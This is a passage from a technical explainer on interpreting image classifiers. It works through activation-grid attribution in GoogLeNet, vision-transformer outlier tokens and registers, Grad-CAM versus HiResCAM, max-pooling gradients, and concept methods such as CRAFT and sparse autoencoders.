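An activation grid keeps those positions. The outermost ring of the mixed4d grid has 52 of the 196 cells. If the effective field is about 110 pixels across, padding affects the three outermost rings, which contain 132 cells, though it probably affects the innermost one only slightly. An odd picture in a corner may be a response to the border and have little to do with the photograph.

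Padding also affects how the program makes the pictures. Every position in a 48-pixel image is close to an edge. For a cell in the middle of the grid, the layer's original response came from a spot surrounded by more of the photograph, but the program tries to match that response using a small image surrounded by padding.

### Can a transformer have a grid?

Many newer image networks are vision transformers. A typical one cuts a 224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It adds information about the patch's position to each token, then passes the tokens through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which doesn't belong to any patch and which the network uses for its final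 answer.

A vision transformer's vectors are easy to lay out as an activation grid because there is one per patch, in the same 14 by 14 arrangement as mixed4d. However, every token's receptive field is the whole photograph from the first layer onwards. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers, found that some parts of the lowest layers already draw on most of the image.

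In practice, most tokens seem to remain local. In *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) averaged the features of the central token in the last layer, calculated the gradient of that average with respect to every pixel, and averaged the positive values over many images. The token's own patch clearly had the most influence, nearby patches had some, and distant ones had less. When they replaced the learned position information with random values, nearby patches no longer had more influence than distant ones. This suggests that the network learns to favour nearby patches, whereas in a convolutional network the windows enforce this. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averaged over 50,000 images and also found influence concentrated around the centre in DeiT-S, a small transformer.

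In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that individual features are local too. They optimised an image to activate one feature in the fifth layer of the transformer ViT-B/16, and it looked like gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, that feature was active at the patches of gravel but not at the lizard.

In the last layer, by contrast, even a token over the grass contains much of the information needed to identify the dog. Ghiasi and colleagues took the part of the network that normally classifies the image from the class token and applied it to single patch tokens, without retraining. It still classified 75.75% of images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% for the normal network, and almost any patch worked.

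This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that last-layer tokens depend mostly on their own patches, but the two studies measured different things. A token has hundreds of features, and most could remain sensitive to the token's own patch while enough of the others carry information about the class. A grid cell for such a token would mix both kinds of information without showing which parts of the picture came from the patch.

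Researchers have adapted feature visualisation to transformers, but the examples here don't produce grids. Ghiasi and colleagues optimise an image to increase one feature's total activation over all patches, which gives one picture per feature. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also combines all tokens. Its pictures for ViT-B/16 were more diffuse than those for three convolutional networks and lacked clear boundaries.

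To make a true grid, the program would record the token at each patch and optimise an image until the token at one chosen position matched it. Three problems would arise:

- The choice of vector matters. Ghiasi and colleagues got mostly noise when they optimised for the 768-number vectors used in self-attention, but recognisable pictures for the 3,072 values inside each layer's feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. They suspect that the shorter vectors pack too many concepts together.
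- A 48-pixel image contains only nine patches, and the network learned its position information for 196. A full-sized image for each cell would avoid this mismatch but require far more computation.
- In a full-sized image, the program could raise the score at one position by putting the relevant object somewhere else, because self-attention would carry the information across.

### Background patches with global information

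Some tokens contain little information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed bright specks in the background of maps made from several large transformers. The specks came from tokens with an unusually large norm, or magnitude. In the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers tended to appear in uniform areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

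To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to extract different kinds of information from a single token. The table compares outliers with normal tokens.

| Test | Normal token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the patch's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Reconstructing the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Naming the class of the image, ImageNet | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
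| Naming the aircraft model | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Naming the car model | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

The outliers held less information about their own patches and more about the image as a whole. The difference is small on ImageNet but very large on images of aircraft and cars. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store global information.

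In a grid, cells over empty sky might then show parts of an aircraft. Scaling the cells by magnitude would make the problem worse, because these cells would be the largest.

Darcet and colleagues addressed the outliers by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in all three kinds of transformer they tried. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and found a way to add registers to a trained network without retraining it.

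Registers should help patch tokens describe their own places more accurately, but a grid of those tokens may then miss information that the network used for its answer. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token can draw on the registers instead of the patches.

Researchers still disagree about what the outliers contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that registers group images by meaning, while outliers are more closely associated with structure and texture. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that registers and outliers do the same job. Researchers also define outliers differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some by definition, and only further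 tests can show whether they behave unusually.

The same problem affects attempts to describe patches in words. A vision-language model passes patch tokens to a language model, whose final step converts internal vectors into words. Applying that step to the vector at each patch's position gives a grid of words, one per patch. But each word reflects what its vector contains, which for an outlier may have little to do with the patch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that moving the outliers into registers improved the match between a vision-language model's text and the relevant parts of the image.

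### What a cell's position supports

Suppose the mixed4d grid shows a floppy ear at a cell over the dog's head. Because GoogLeNet is convolutional, it's reasonable to say that the layer responded to something nearby, probably within about 50 pixels of the cell's centre. But the ear may lie outside the cell's 16-pixel square, and a row of cells showing ears doesn't trace the ear's outline. Near the edge of the photograph, padding may be partly responsible for what a cell shows.

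For a transformer, the same claim needs evidence about the particular token. In the middle layers, a token of ordinary norm probably describes its own patch and some of the surroundings. In the last layer, or when the norm is an outlier, a token's position alone doesn't show what is at that place in the photograph.

In both kinds of network, we can test whether a cell describes the area beneath it by covering that area, running the photograph through the network again, and comparing the cell's new activation vector with the old one. We can then uncover that area and repeat the test with a distant area covered. If covering the distant area changes the vector more, the cell's position is a poor guide to what it describes.

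## How does the grid show which regions affected the decision?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives each grid cell an attribution score for each class. The score estimates how much the activation vector at that position raised or lowered the class's logit. A cell over the dog's head might have a positive score for "Labrador retriever" and a negative one for "tiger cat".

### The score for one position

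To score a position for a class, the program multiplies each activation at that position by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products:

score = h · (gradient of the class's logit with respect to h)

Here h is the activation vector at the position. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the logit would rise if one channel became slightly more active there. The 2018 article describes this calculation in words, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* writes it as a formula.

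This gradient, unlike the one that produces the pictures, starts from a class logit at the end of the network and goes back only to the hidden layer.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for ears and one for fur:

| Position | Activations h | Gradient for the class | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (−1, 2) | 3 × (−1) + 0 × 2 | −3 |

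The ear channel counts for the class at position 1 but against it at position 2. A channel can have opposite effects in two places because later layers combine it with whatever the network detected nearby. The fur channel counts slightly against the class at position 1. It contributes nothing at position 2 because it isn't active there, although the logit would rise if it were.

The score is a linear approximation of how much the logit would fall if all the activations at one position were reduced to zero while the rest of the layer stayed the same. The gradient gives the rate at which the logit starts to change as those activations are turned down together. If that rate stayed constant all the way to zero, the logit would fall by exactly the score. In the example, silencing position 1 would then lower the logit by 1, and silencing position 2 would raise it by 3.

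In a real network, the rate can change as the activation changes. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts 2 from the ear activation, outputs zero if the result is negative, and adds its output directly to the logit. If the ear activation is 3, the unit outputs 1. The gradient is 1, so the ear's score is 3 × 1 = 3. But removing the ear would lower the logit by only 1, because the unit's output can't fall below zero.

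For mixed5b, GoogLeNet's last module, the approximation is exact. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions, and each logit is a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant. Each position's score is therefore its actual share of the sum. Three more modules and a max pooling layer come between mixed4d and the logits, so the scores for mixed4d are only estimates.

The direct alternative is to set the activations at each position to zero in turn and run the rest of the network again. That takes 196 runs for mixed4d, while a single gradient calculation gives the scores of all 196 positions for one class. Researchers who study language models often replace an activation with the one from a different input and check how the output changes, which requires a new run for every replacement. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a similar shortcut, which estimates the effect of each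 replacement by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. Using zero as the replacement and reversing the sign of the estimate gives the grid's score.

The formula applies to logits. A higher logit doesn't always mean a higher probability, because the network calculates each probability from the logits of all the classes. If the ear adds 1 to the logit for "Labrador retriever" and 2 to the logit for "golden retriever", the Labrador's probability may fall.

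### All 1,000 classes at once

For mixed4d, the overlay needs 196,000 scores, one for each pair of position and class. A program can compute them one class at a time, scoring all the positions together, which takes 1,000 calculations. It can also work one position at a time, finding the effect of that position's activation vector on all the logits, which takes 196. The second method is especially useful for an activation atlas, which needs the scores for every class but uses only one position from each photograph.

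Nobody could compare 1,000 separate heatmaps, so the interface uses dimensionality reduction to turn the 1,000 scores at each position into a few numbers. These determine the cell's colour. The reduction is designed to keep similar lists of scores similar, so cells that support similar classes should have similar colours. For example, the cells over the dog might share one colour and those over the cat another.

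The colours overlay the version of the grid in which a cell's area grows with the magnitude of its activation vector. Even a large cell with a vivid picture may have scores close to zero if the later layers make little use of what this layer detected there.

A colour alone doesn't identify a class, and two cells with similar colours can have different scores because the reduction discards some of the differences. When the reader points at a cell, a legend lists the classes that position contributed to most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls the colours an "information scent", a term from research on how people search for information that refers to cues suggesting where to look.

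Having scores for all the classes helps because a feature that supports one class may support another more strongly. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a group of pictures of windows in mixed4d had a high score for "fireboat" but an even higher one for "streetcar". On a heatmap for "fireboat" alone, the windows would look like good evidence of a fireboat. The two scores together show that the network must use something else, such as the water, to tell a fireboat from a streetcar.

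A list of top classes can also leave out a relevant one. The same article mentions that fish contribute to the class "snorkel", presumably because fish and snorkellers often appear in the same photographs. A cell containing a fish may contribute more to the classes for several kinds of fish, so "snorkel" might not appear on the list. Anyone investigating a particular class should look up its score directly.

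The legend is probably less informative for early layers. In the activation atlases, the scores there were very small and the top classes fairly arbitrary, because a texture is weak evidence of the class without its surroundings. The scores were also averaged over many photographs, so opposite effects could cancel out. A single cell in an activation grid, which isn't averaged, may have larger scores, but they depend just as much on the surroundings.

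### Did the floppy ear matter?

A pixel heatmap can show that the pixels of the dog's ear affected the answer. The overlay helps a reader judge whether the floppy ear that mixed4d detected at that position counted towards "Labrador retriever". The score measures the effect of the layer's response, and the picture suggests what the layer detected.

The score measures only the combined effect on the decision of everything the layer detected at a position. The picture and the score also weight the channels differently. A channel's influence on the picture is proportional to its activation, but its influence on the score also depends on the gradient.

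For example, suppose a cell has an activation of 10 for ears and 1 for collars. The picture will mostly show an ear. If the gradient for "Labrador retriever" is 0 for ears and 3 for collars, the score is 10 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, which comes entirely from the collar. The ear had no effect, though someone who saw it in a cell with a positive score would naturally conclude that it supported the Labrador.

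Opposite effects within a cell can also cancel out. If the ear adds 4 to the logit and the fur subtracts 4, the cell's score is zero, the same as for a cell where nothing affected the logit. Scoring channels or groups of channels separately would reveal the difference.

A cell's activation vector depends on more than the square of the image beneath it, so a high score for a cell over the dog's ear doesn't mean that those particular pixels were necessary for the decision.

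### From one hidden layer to another

The formula also works between two hidden layers. The interface in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows several layers at once. When the reader points at a position in one layer, heatmaps over the other layers highlight the positions connected to it. For example, pointing at a dog's head in a late layer might highlight an ear and a snout in mixed4d.

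The calculation needs a single number as its target, but a position in a later layer has an activation vector, u. A natural choice is its magnitude, |u|. The score then estimates how much smaller |u| would be if the earlier layer had detected nothing at the position being scored. This estimate should be most accurate for neighbouring layers, since the relationship between them is close to linear.

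The scores can't be reliably joined into a chain. The ear can contribute to the head, and the head to "Labrador retriever", without the ear supporting the Labrador, because the class may depend on a different part of the head's activation vector.

Suppose the head's activation vector is u = (4, 4), and the gradient of the Labrador logit at that position is (−1, 3). The head's score is 4 × (−1) + 4 × 3 = 8, so it supports the class. Suppose the ear produced all of the first activation and none of the second. The ear then contributed half of the head's total activation, but its effect on the logit through the head is 4 × (−1) = −4. This effect is negative even though the ear's contribution to the head and the head's score are both positive.

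The score from the ear's position directly to the class avoids this mistake, because the gradient combines the effects of every route between them. The scores between layers are better for finding out how the network assembled the head than why it chose the class.

### CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Several heatmap methods also multiply activations by weights for a class, but they get the weights in different ways.

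Class Activation Mapping (CAM) works only for networks that average each channel of their last convolutional layer over all positions and then use one layer of weights to turn the averages into logits. At each position, CAM multiplies each channel's activation by the class's weight for that channel and adds up the products. It doesn't need to calculate a gradient.

Grad-CAM extends this to other networks and to earlier layers. For each channel, it averages the gradient of the class's logit over all positions to get a single weight for the whole image. At each position, it multiplies the activations by these weights and adds up the products. Finally, it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1.

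In the example with two positions, the ear channel's gradients are 1 and −1, which average to a weight of 0. The fur channel's gradients are −1 and 2, which average to a weight of 0.5. Before setting negative scores to zero, Grad-CAM gives position 1 a score of 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and position 2 a score of 3 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0, whereas the grid's scores were 1 and −3. Averaging removed the ear channel from the scores, even though it had the larger effect at both positions.

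Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, so it gives 1 and −3. The activation grid had used the same product two years earlier. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* had already described the grid's formula as similar to Grad-CAM without the averaging.

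The difference between the methods can be large enough to change the finished heatmap. The table adds a second class, whose gradients have the opposite signs:

| Class | Position | Grid and HiResCAM | Grad-CAM before clipping | Grad-CAM after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For class A, clipping would hide the −3, so both methods would highlight only position 1. For class B, Grad-CAM's heatmap would be blank, even though position 2 has a score of 3.

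Draelos and Carin explain that the problem arises because each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM heatmap has to follow the pattern of that channel's activations or exactly reverse it. A channel therefore can't count for the class in one place and against it in another. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM highlighted a potted plant, which suggested that the network had recognised the class from the plant alone. HiResCAM highlighted other parts of the photograph as well.

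Averaging the gradient over positions changes nothing when it is the same at every position. In mixed5b, the gradient at each of the 49 positions is the class's weights divided by 49. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same heatmap, because rescaling the scores removes the factor of 49. In mixed4d, the gradient varies between positions, so the choice of method affects the heatmap.

Draelos and Carin recommend using HiResCAM on the last convolutional layer. They proved that it reflects the network's calculation there if only one layer of weights follows. The grid often uses the formula on earlier layers, which the proof doesn't cover.

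An older method, Gradient × Input, computes the same product for the photograph's pixels. According to Draelos and Carin, pixel-level heatmaps look like white noise and in practice don't differ much between classes. Gradients become less noisy closer to the output, but in GoogLeNet they are still noisy enough at the hidden layers to cause problems.

### Uneven gradients from max pooling

An advantage of Grad-CAM's averaging is that it smooths out irregular gradients. The grid's formula uses the gradient at each position separately, so any irregularity appears in the overlay. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found that GoogLeNet's max pooling layers caused a lot of noise and checkerboard patterns, and changed the calculation to remove them.

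A max pooling layer passes on only the largest activation in each window, so that activation gets the whole gradient. Suppose the dog's ear covers two neighbouring positions in the same window, with activations of 3 and 2.9. Only the first gets any gradient, even though the layer detected almost the same thing at both. A slight change in the photograph could switch which one gets it. The overlay would show a few bright specks on an ear that the layer had detected evenly.

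The 2018 article replaces this rule with a relaxed one that divides the gradient among the activations in proportion to their size. Activations of 3 and 2.9 then get about 51% and 49% of the gradient. The forward calculation doesn't change, so the network still gives the same answer.

The relaxation makes less sense when the activations are far apart. If they are 3 and 1, it gives 75% of the gradient to the first and 25% to the second. But removing the smaller activation would change nothing, because the larger of 3 and 0 is still 3. The table compares the scores with the actual effect of removing each activation, assuming that the pooling layer's output adds directly to the logit:

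| | Activation of 3 | Activation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the true gradient | 3 | 0 |
| Score with the relaxed gradient | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Fall in the logit if only this activation is removed | 2 | 0 |

The true gradient gives the correct score for the smaller activation but too high a score for the larger one. If the 3 were removed, the 1 would take its place, so the logit would fall by only 2. The relaxed score of 2.25 happens to be closer, but the relaxation also assigns the smaller activation an effect it didn't have.

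One could defend this by treating the smaller activation as a backup, since removing it would lower the logit by 1 if the larger one were already gone. That is relevant to finding where the photograph contained evidence for a class, but the true gradient gives a better account of the smaller activation when the question is which regions produced this particular answer.

The relaxed scores also no longer add up to the output. They sum to 2.5, whereas the scores from the true gradient sum to 3, which is what the pooling layer passes on.

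The details of the code can change the result further. A post on the PyTorch forum, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, contains a relaxation adapted from older TensorFlow code. It calculates the gradient by replacing the maximum with the average squared activation divided by the average size of the activations. The resulting gradient isn't quite proportional to activation, though a comment in the code describes it that way.

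For activations of 3 and 1, the formula gives 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. If we ignore a small constant that prevents division by zero, its exact gradient is 0.875 for the larger activation and −0.125 for the smaller one. The second gradient is negative because lowering the 1 to 0 would raise the result from 2.5 to 3. A region with a weak response could therefore appear to count against a class even though the network's answer didn't depend on it.

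### Removing the checkerboard

The relaxation doesn't remove all the unevenness, because some positions belong to more pooling windows than others. Between mixed4e and mixed5a, GoogLeNet has a max pooling layer with 3 × 3 windows that move two positions at a time. Along a row, the windows cover positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so position 3 lies in two windows and position 4 in only one. In two dimensions, a position away from the border lies in one, two or four windows.

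Even if every window divided its gradient equally, a position in four windows would get four times as much as a position in one. This produces a regular pattern in the scores that is unrelated to the photograph's content. The convolutions in mixed4e probably blur the pattern somewhat as the gradient passes back to mixed4d. One way to cancel the pattern would be to divide each position's gradient by the number of windows that contain it.

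Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding*, also found noisy, checkerboard-like heatmaps at a network's final layer and traced them to max pooling, which sends the whole gradient to the largest activation. Networks that reduce their resolution with convolutions have the same problem. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, studied it in the hidden layers of image classifiers and of networks that detect tumours in tissue scans. Their methods reduced the noise in the gradient and produced smoother heatmaps.

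The checkerboard may not be noise. A position in four windows has more routes to the output than a position in one, so its activations may really have more influence on the answer. But the pattern depends on how the windows line up with the photograph. If the dog were 16 pixels further to the left, its ear would move by one position in mixed4d, and its score could change even though the ear looked the same. Removing the checkerboard makes it easier to compare the ear with other parts of the photograph, but the scores then describe less exactly how the network handled this particular photograph.

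Because of these corrections, the overlay's scores for mixed4d can differ from HiResCAM's, although the formula is the same. The corrections have no effect at mixed5b, since there is no max pooling between that layer and the logits.

Calculating the scores with and without the corrections is a useful check for earlier layers. If a whole region has positive scores only with the relaxed gradient, those scores may come from activations that the pooling layer discarded because a neighbour was larger. Setting the region's activations to zero would then show whether the logit falls.

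## Can the features mixed in one cell be told apart?

The features in a cell can't be told apart from its picture or score, because each adds together everything the layer detected at that position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges this problem and offers two other ways to divide the activations: by channel and by groups of neurons.

Suppose a layer has three positions and three channels. Each entry in the table is one channel's contribution at one position to the logit for "Labrador retriever", calculated as the channel's activation there multiplied by the gradient.

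| | Floppy ear | Stripes | Grass | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Position 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Total for the channel | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Position 1 has a score of zero, although it contains the strongest evidence both for and against the Labrador. Its picture might show an ear with stripes, but it wouldn't show that the two had opposite effects.

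### Scores for whole channels

Channel attribution adds up the columns of the table instead of the rows, so each detector gets one score for the whole photograph. The ear scores 5 and the stripes score −5, which separates the two features that cancelled out at position 1. But the grass now scores zero, because it counted for the class at position 2 and against it at position 3.

The 2018 interface shows the ready-made pictures of the channels that contributed most. When the reader points at a picture, a heatmap of that channel's activations appears over the photograph. The heatmap shows where the layer detected a feature, such as an ear, but not where that feature affected the answer, so it restores only some of the lost information about place.

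There are also too many channels to go through. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that understanding all those with a slight effect would take hours. Keeping every entry of the table separate would prevent any cancelling but produce one score per activation for each class.

### Neuron groups

As a compromise, the article divides the activations into a few neuron groups. Each group is an NMF pattern, like those the grid program uses to make neighbouring pictures match. A group's picture is an image optimised for its pattern's mixture of channels. Multiplying that mixture by a map of how strongly the pattern appears at each position gives the group's share of the activations, and multiplying that share by the gradient gives the group's score.

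Six groups at mixed4d have these scores for the photograph of the dog and the cat. They are ordered from left to right by where each is strongest in the photograph.

| Group | "Labrador retriever" | "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |
| Total | 4.37 | −0.17 |

Three groups together raised the "tiger cat" logit by 2.63, and the other three lowered it by 2.80. These effects nearly cancel, so the total alone would suggest that the layer provided hardly any evidence about the cat.

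Neuron groups keep the layout of the photograph and replace 196 pictures with six, but they lose most of the variation between cells. Something small that appears in a single cell, such as a collar, probably won't get its own group.

The groups suit only one photograph because their patterns reflect which features happen to occur together in it. If every floppy ear in a photograph is next to yellow fur, one pattern can cover both. That pattern would fit a photograph of a black dog badly, and none of the first photograph's patterns would be much use for a fireboat. For the same reason, nobody can look up how group 2 behaves in other photographs.

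The groups depend on what the program factorises, too. Take three features with these values:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Collar | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Factorising the activations would give most weight to the ear, which the layer detected most strongly. Factorising the gradients would favour the whiskers, which would change the answer most if they were present. Factorising the attributions would pick out the collar, the only one of the three that contributed to this answer. The 2018 groups come from activations, so they summarise what the layer detected better than they explain the decision.

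### Channels that respond to unrelated things

Scoring each channel separately helps only if each channel stands for one thing, and many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is polysemantic. If it contributes to the answer, the reader can't tell from its score whether a cat or a car was responsible, and its ready-made picture may show the wrong one.

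A possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, two channels could represent three features:

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 |

Channel 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both ears and wheels, but the values of the two channels together are usually enough to distinguish them. This fails when an ear and some grass appear at the same position, because their combined activations are the same as those for a wheel. If most features are absent most of the time, such collisions are rare and the network can tolerate them.

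Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but training can favour them even without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron in a model that has to distinguish four equally common kinds of input. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the model has to guess among three whenever it is off. If the neuron responds to two kinds, the model always guesses between two, and its average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) falls from about 0.8 to 0.7.

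An activation grid optimises each picture for the whole activation vector rather than a single channel, so other channels can help show whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars was responding to a cat. But separating the features within the vector requires knowing which combinations of channels belong together, and one photograph rarely contains enough variety to reveal them.

### Directions learned from many images

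A combination of channels is also called a direction, because it is a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for directions that apply across images. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin, and applied NMF to a few thousand frames at once. When they kept only a few directions, factorising attributions usually picked out more relevant features than factorising activations.

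They then tested the directions by editing the network. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and had no measurable effect on the network's other abilities. This is good evidence that the network used that direction. The network also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, since making buzzsaws invisible raised the losses to 32.20%.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a method for image classifiers, learns its directions from crops. It collects photographs that the network assigns to one class, cuts pieces out of them, and enlarges each piece to full size. It then runs the pieces through the network, averages each channel over all positions, and applies NMF to the results. The patterns NMF finds form a "concept bank". For a new photograph, CRAFT keeps the bank fixed and works out only how much of each concept is present. It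 can also draw a heatmap for each concept.

Working with crops reduces the influence of position. Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise an earlier factorisation method for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. If a concept is still unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises them again at an earlier layer.

In one example from the CRAFT paper, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the important regions but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

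They also tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's answers to new images. A score above 1 means that people did better with explanations than without them. CRAFT, which separates the concepts, scored 1.53 for telling huskies from wolves, against 1.34 for Grad-CAM. For fossil leaves, it scored 1.15, hardly better than the best heatmaps at 1.13. For two kinds of fox, it scored 0.87, and no method helped.

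### Are directions clearer than neurons?

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons with directions in the activations. They chose 80 neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, used CRAFT to find ten directions in the activations, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

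Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or a direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two further photographs belonged with the strong ones. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the checks.

| Experiment | Learned directions | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
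| Photographs only | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Photographs from more similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Photographs and feature visualisations | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The advantage of directions was statistically significant in all three experiments and larger in deeper layers. Removing a direction also lowered the network's logit more than removing a neuron, except in the earliest group of layers. That comparison somewhat favours directions, because a direction can include part of many neurons.

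Colin and colleagues call the task only a loose proxy for interpretability. People can match photographs that look alike without understanding what they have in common. Single neurons also did fairly well, so the study supports directions as a better unit but doesn't show that channels are useless.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT usually finds a small number of concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features for a whole layer. It is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few features at a time:

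h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the amount of that feature at the position, and b is a fixed starting vector. Training either penalises large amounts or allows only a set number of features to be active. The set of directions is called a dictionary. It can contain many more directions than the layer has channels, so it can represent features in superposition.

An SAE can also split a cell's score among its features. Each feature contributes its amount multiplied by the dot product of its direction and the gradient. For example, suppose a cell has h = (5, 2) and b is zero. With the earlier directions for ear, (1, 0), and wheel, (1, 1), the sum 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) rebuilds h exactly. If the gradient is (2, −5), the cell's score is 5 × 2 + 2 × (−5) = 0. The ear contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and the wheel contributes 2 × (2 − 5) = −6, which add up to that score.

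In practice, the features never rebuild h perfectly, and the remainder may have its own score. To be accurate, a display would show the remainder as a separate entry.

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton trained SAEs on GoogLeNet's early layers, using activation vectors from ten positions in each photograph. One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split this neuron mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Under a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew. The SAE also found detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples.

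Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this to mixed4a through mixed4e. The SAE for mixed4d works on the same vectors that the standard activation grid shows. It replaces each vector's 528 activations with at most 32 active features out of 8,448. Bozoukov gives examples of features, including ones for dog legs and for dogs with fluffy white fur, but not a full catalogue. Feature visualisations of these layers were often very abstract, so Bozoukov needed photographs to make sense of them.

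Both researchers favoured positions with strong activations, because most positions show background. Their SAEs may therefore describe cells with weaker activations less well.

The table compares the methods for a single photograph at mixed4d.

| Method | What the reader sees | Advantage over the grid | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation grid | 196 pictures | – | Separation of the features at each position |
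| Channel attribution | 528 scores, each with a ready-made picture | Separates the detectors | Where each one affected the answer |
| Neuron groups | About six pictures, each with a map and a score | Short enough to take in at once | Small features and comparison between photographs |
| CRAFT | A few concepts, each with example crops and a map | Concepts that can be reused | Features outside the class's main concepts |
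| Sparse autoencoder | Up to 32 features at each position | Fine distinctions that can be reused | A quick overview and the part it fails to rebuild |

### Testing the features

Because an SAE feature is a direction in the layer, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) did this with the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They broke a patch's activation vector into features, changed the amount of one, and rebuilt the vector. Then they added back the part of the original vector that the SAE did not reconstruct, so only the chosen feature differed. They report that changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species as expected, and that they could suppress "sand" or "grass" in a scene without disturbing the rest.

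Names for features still need checking. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. A DINOv2 feature also responded to Brazilian images, but it was not equivalent, because the photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) used SAE features to steer an image generator and found that features from DINOv2 were competitive on images unlike the training data. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the last stage of an aircraft classifier, then blurred parts of the images and suppressed selected features. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft but located them only coarsely, and some were still polysemantic.

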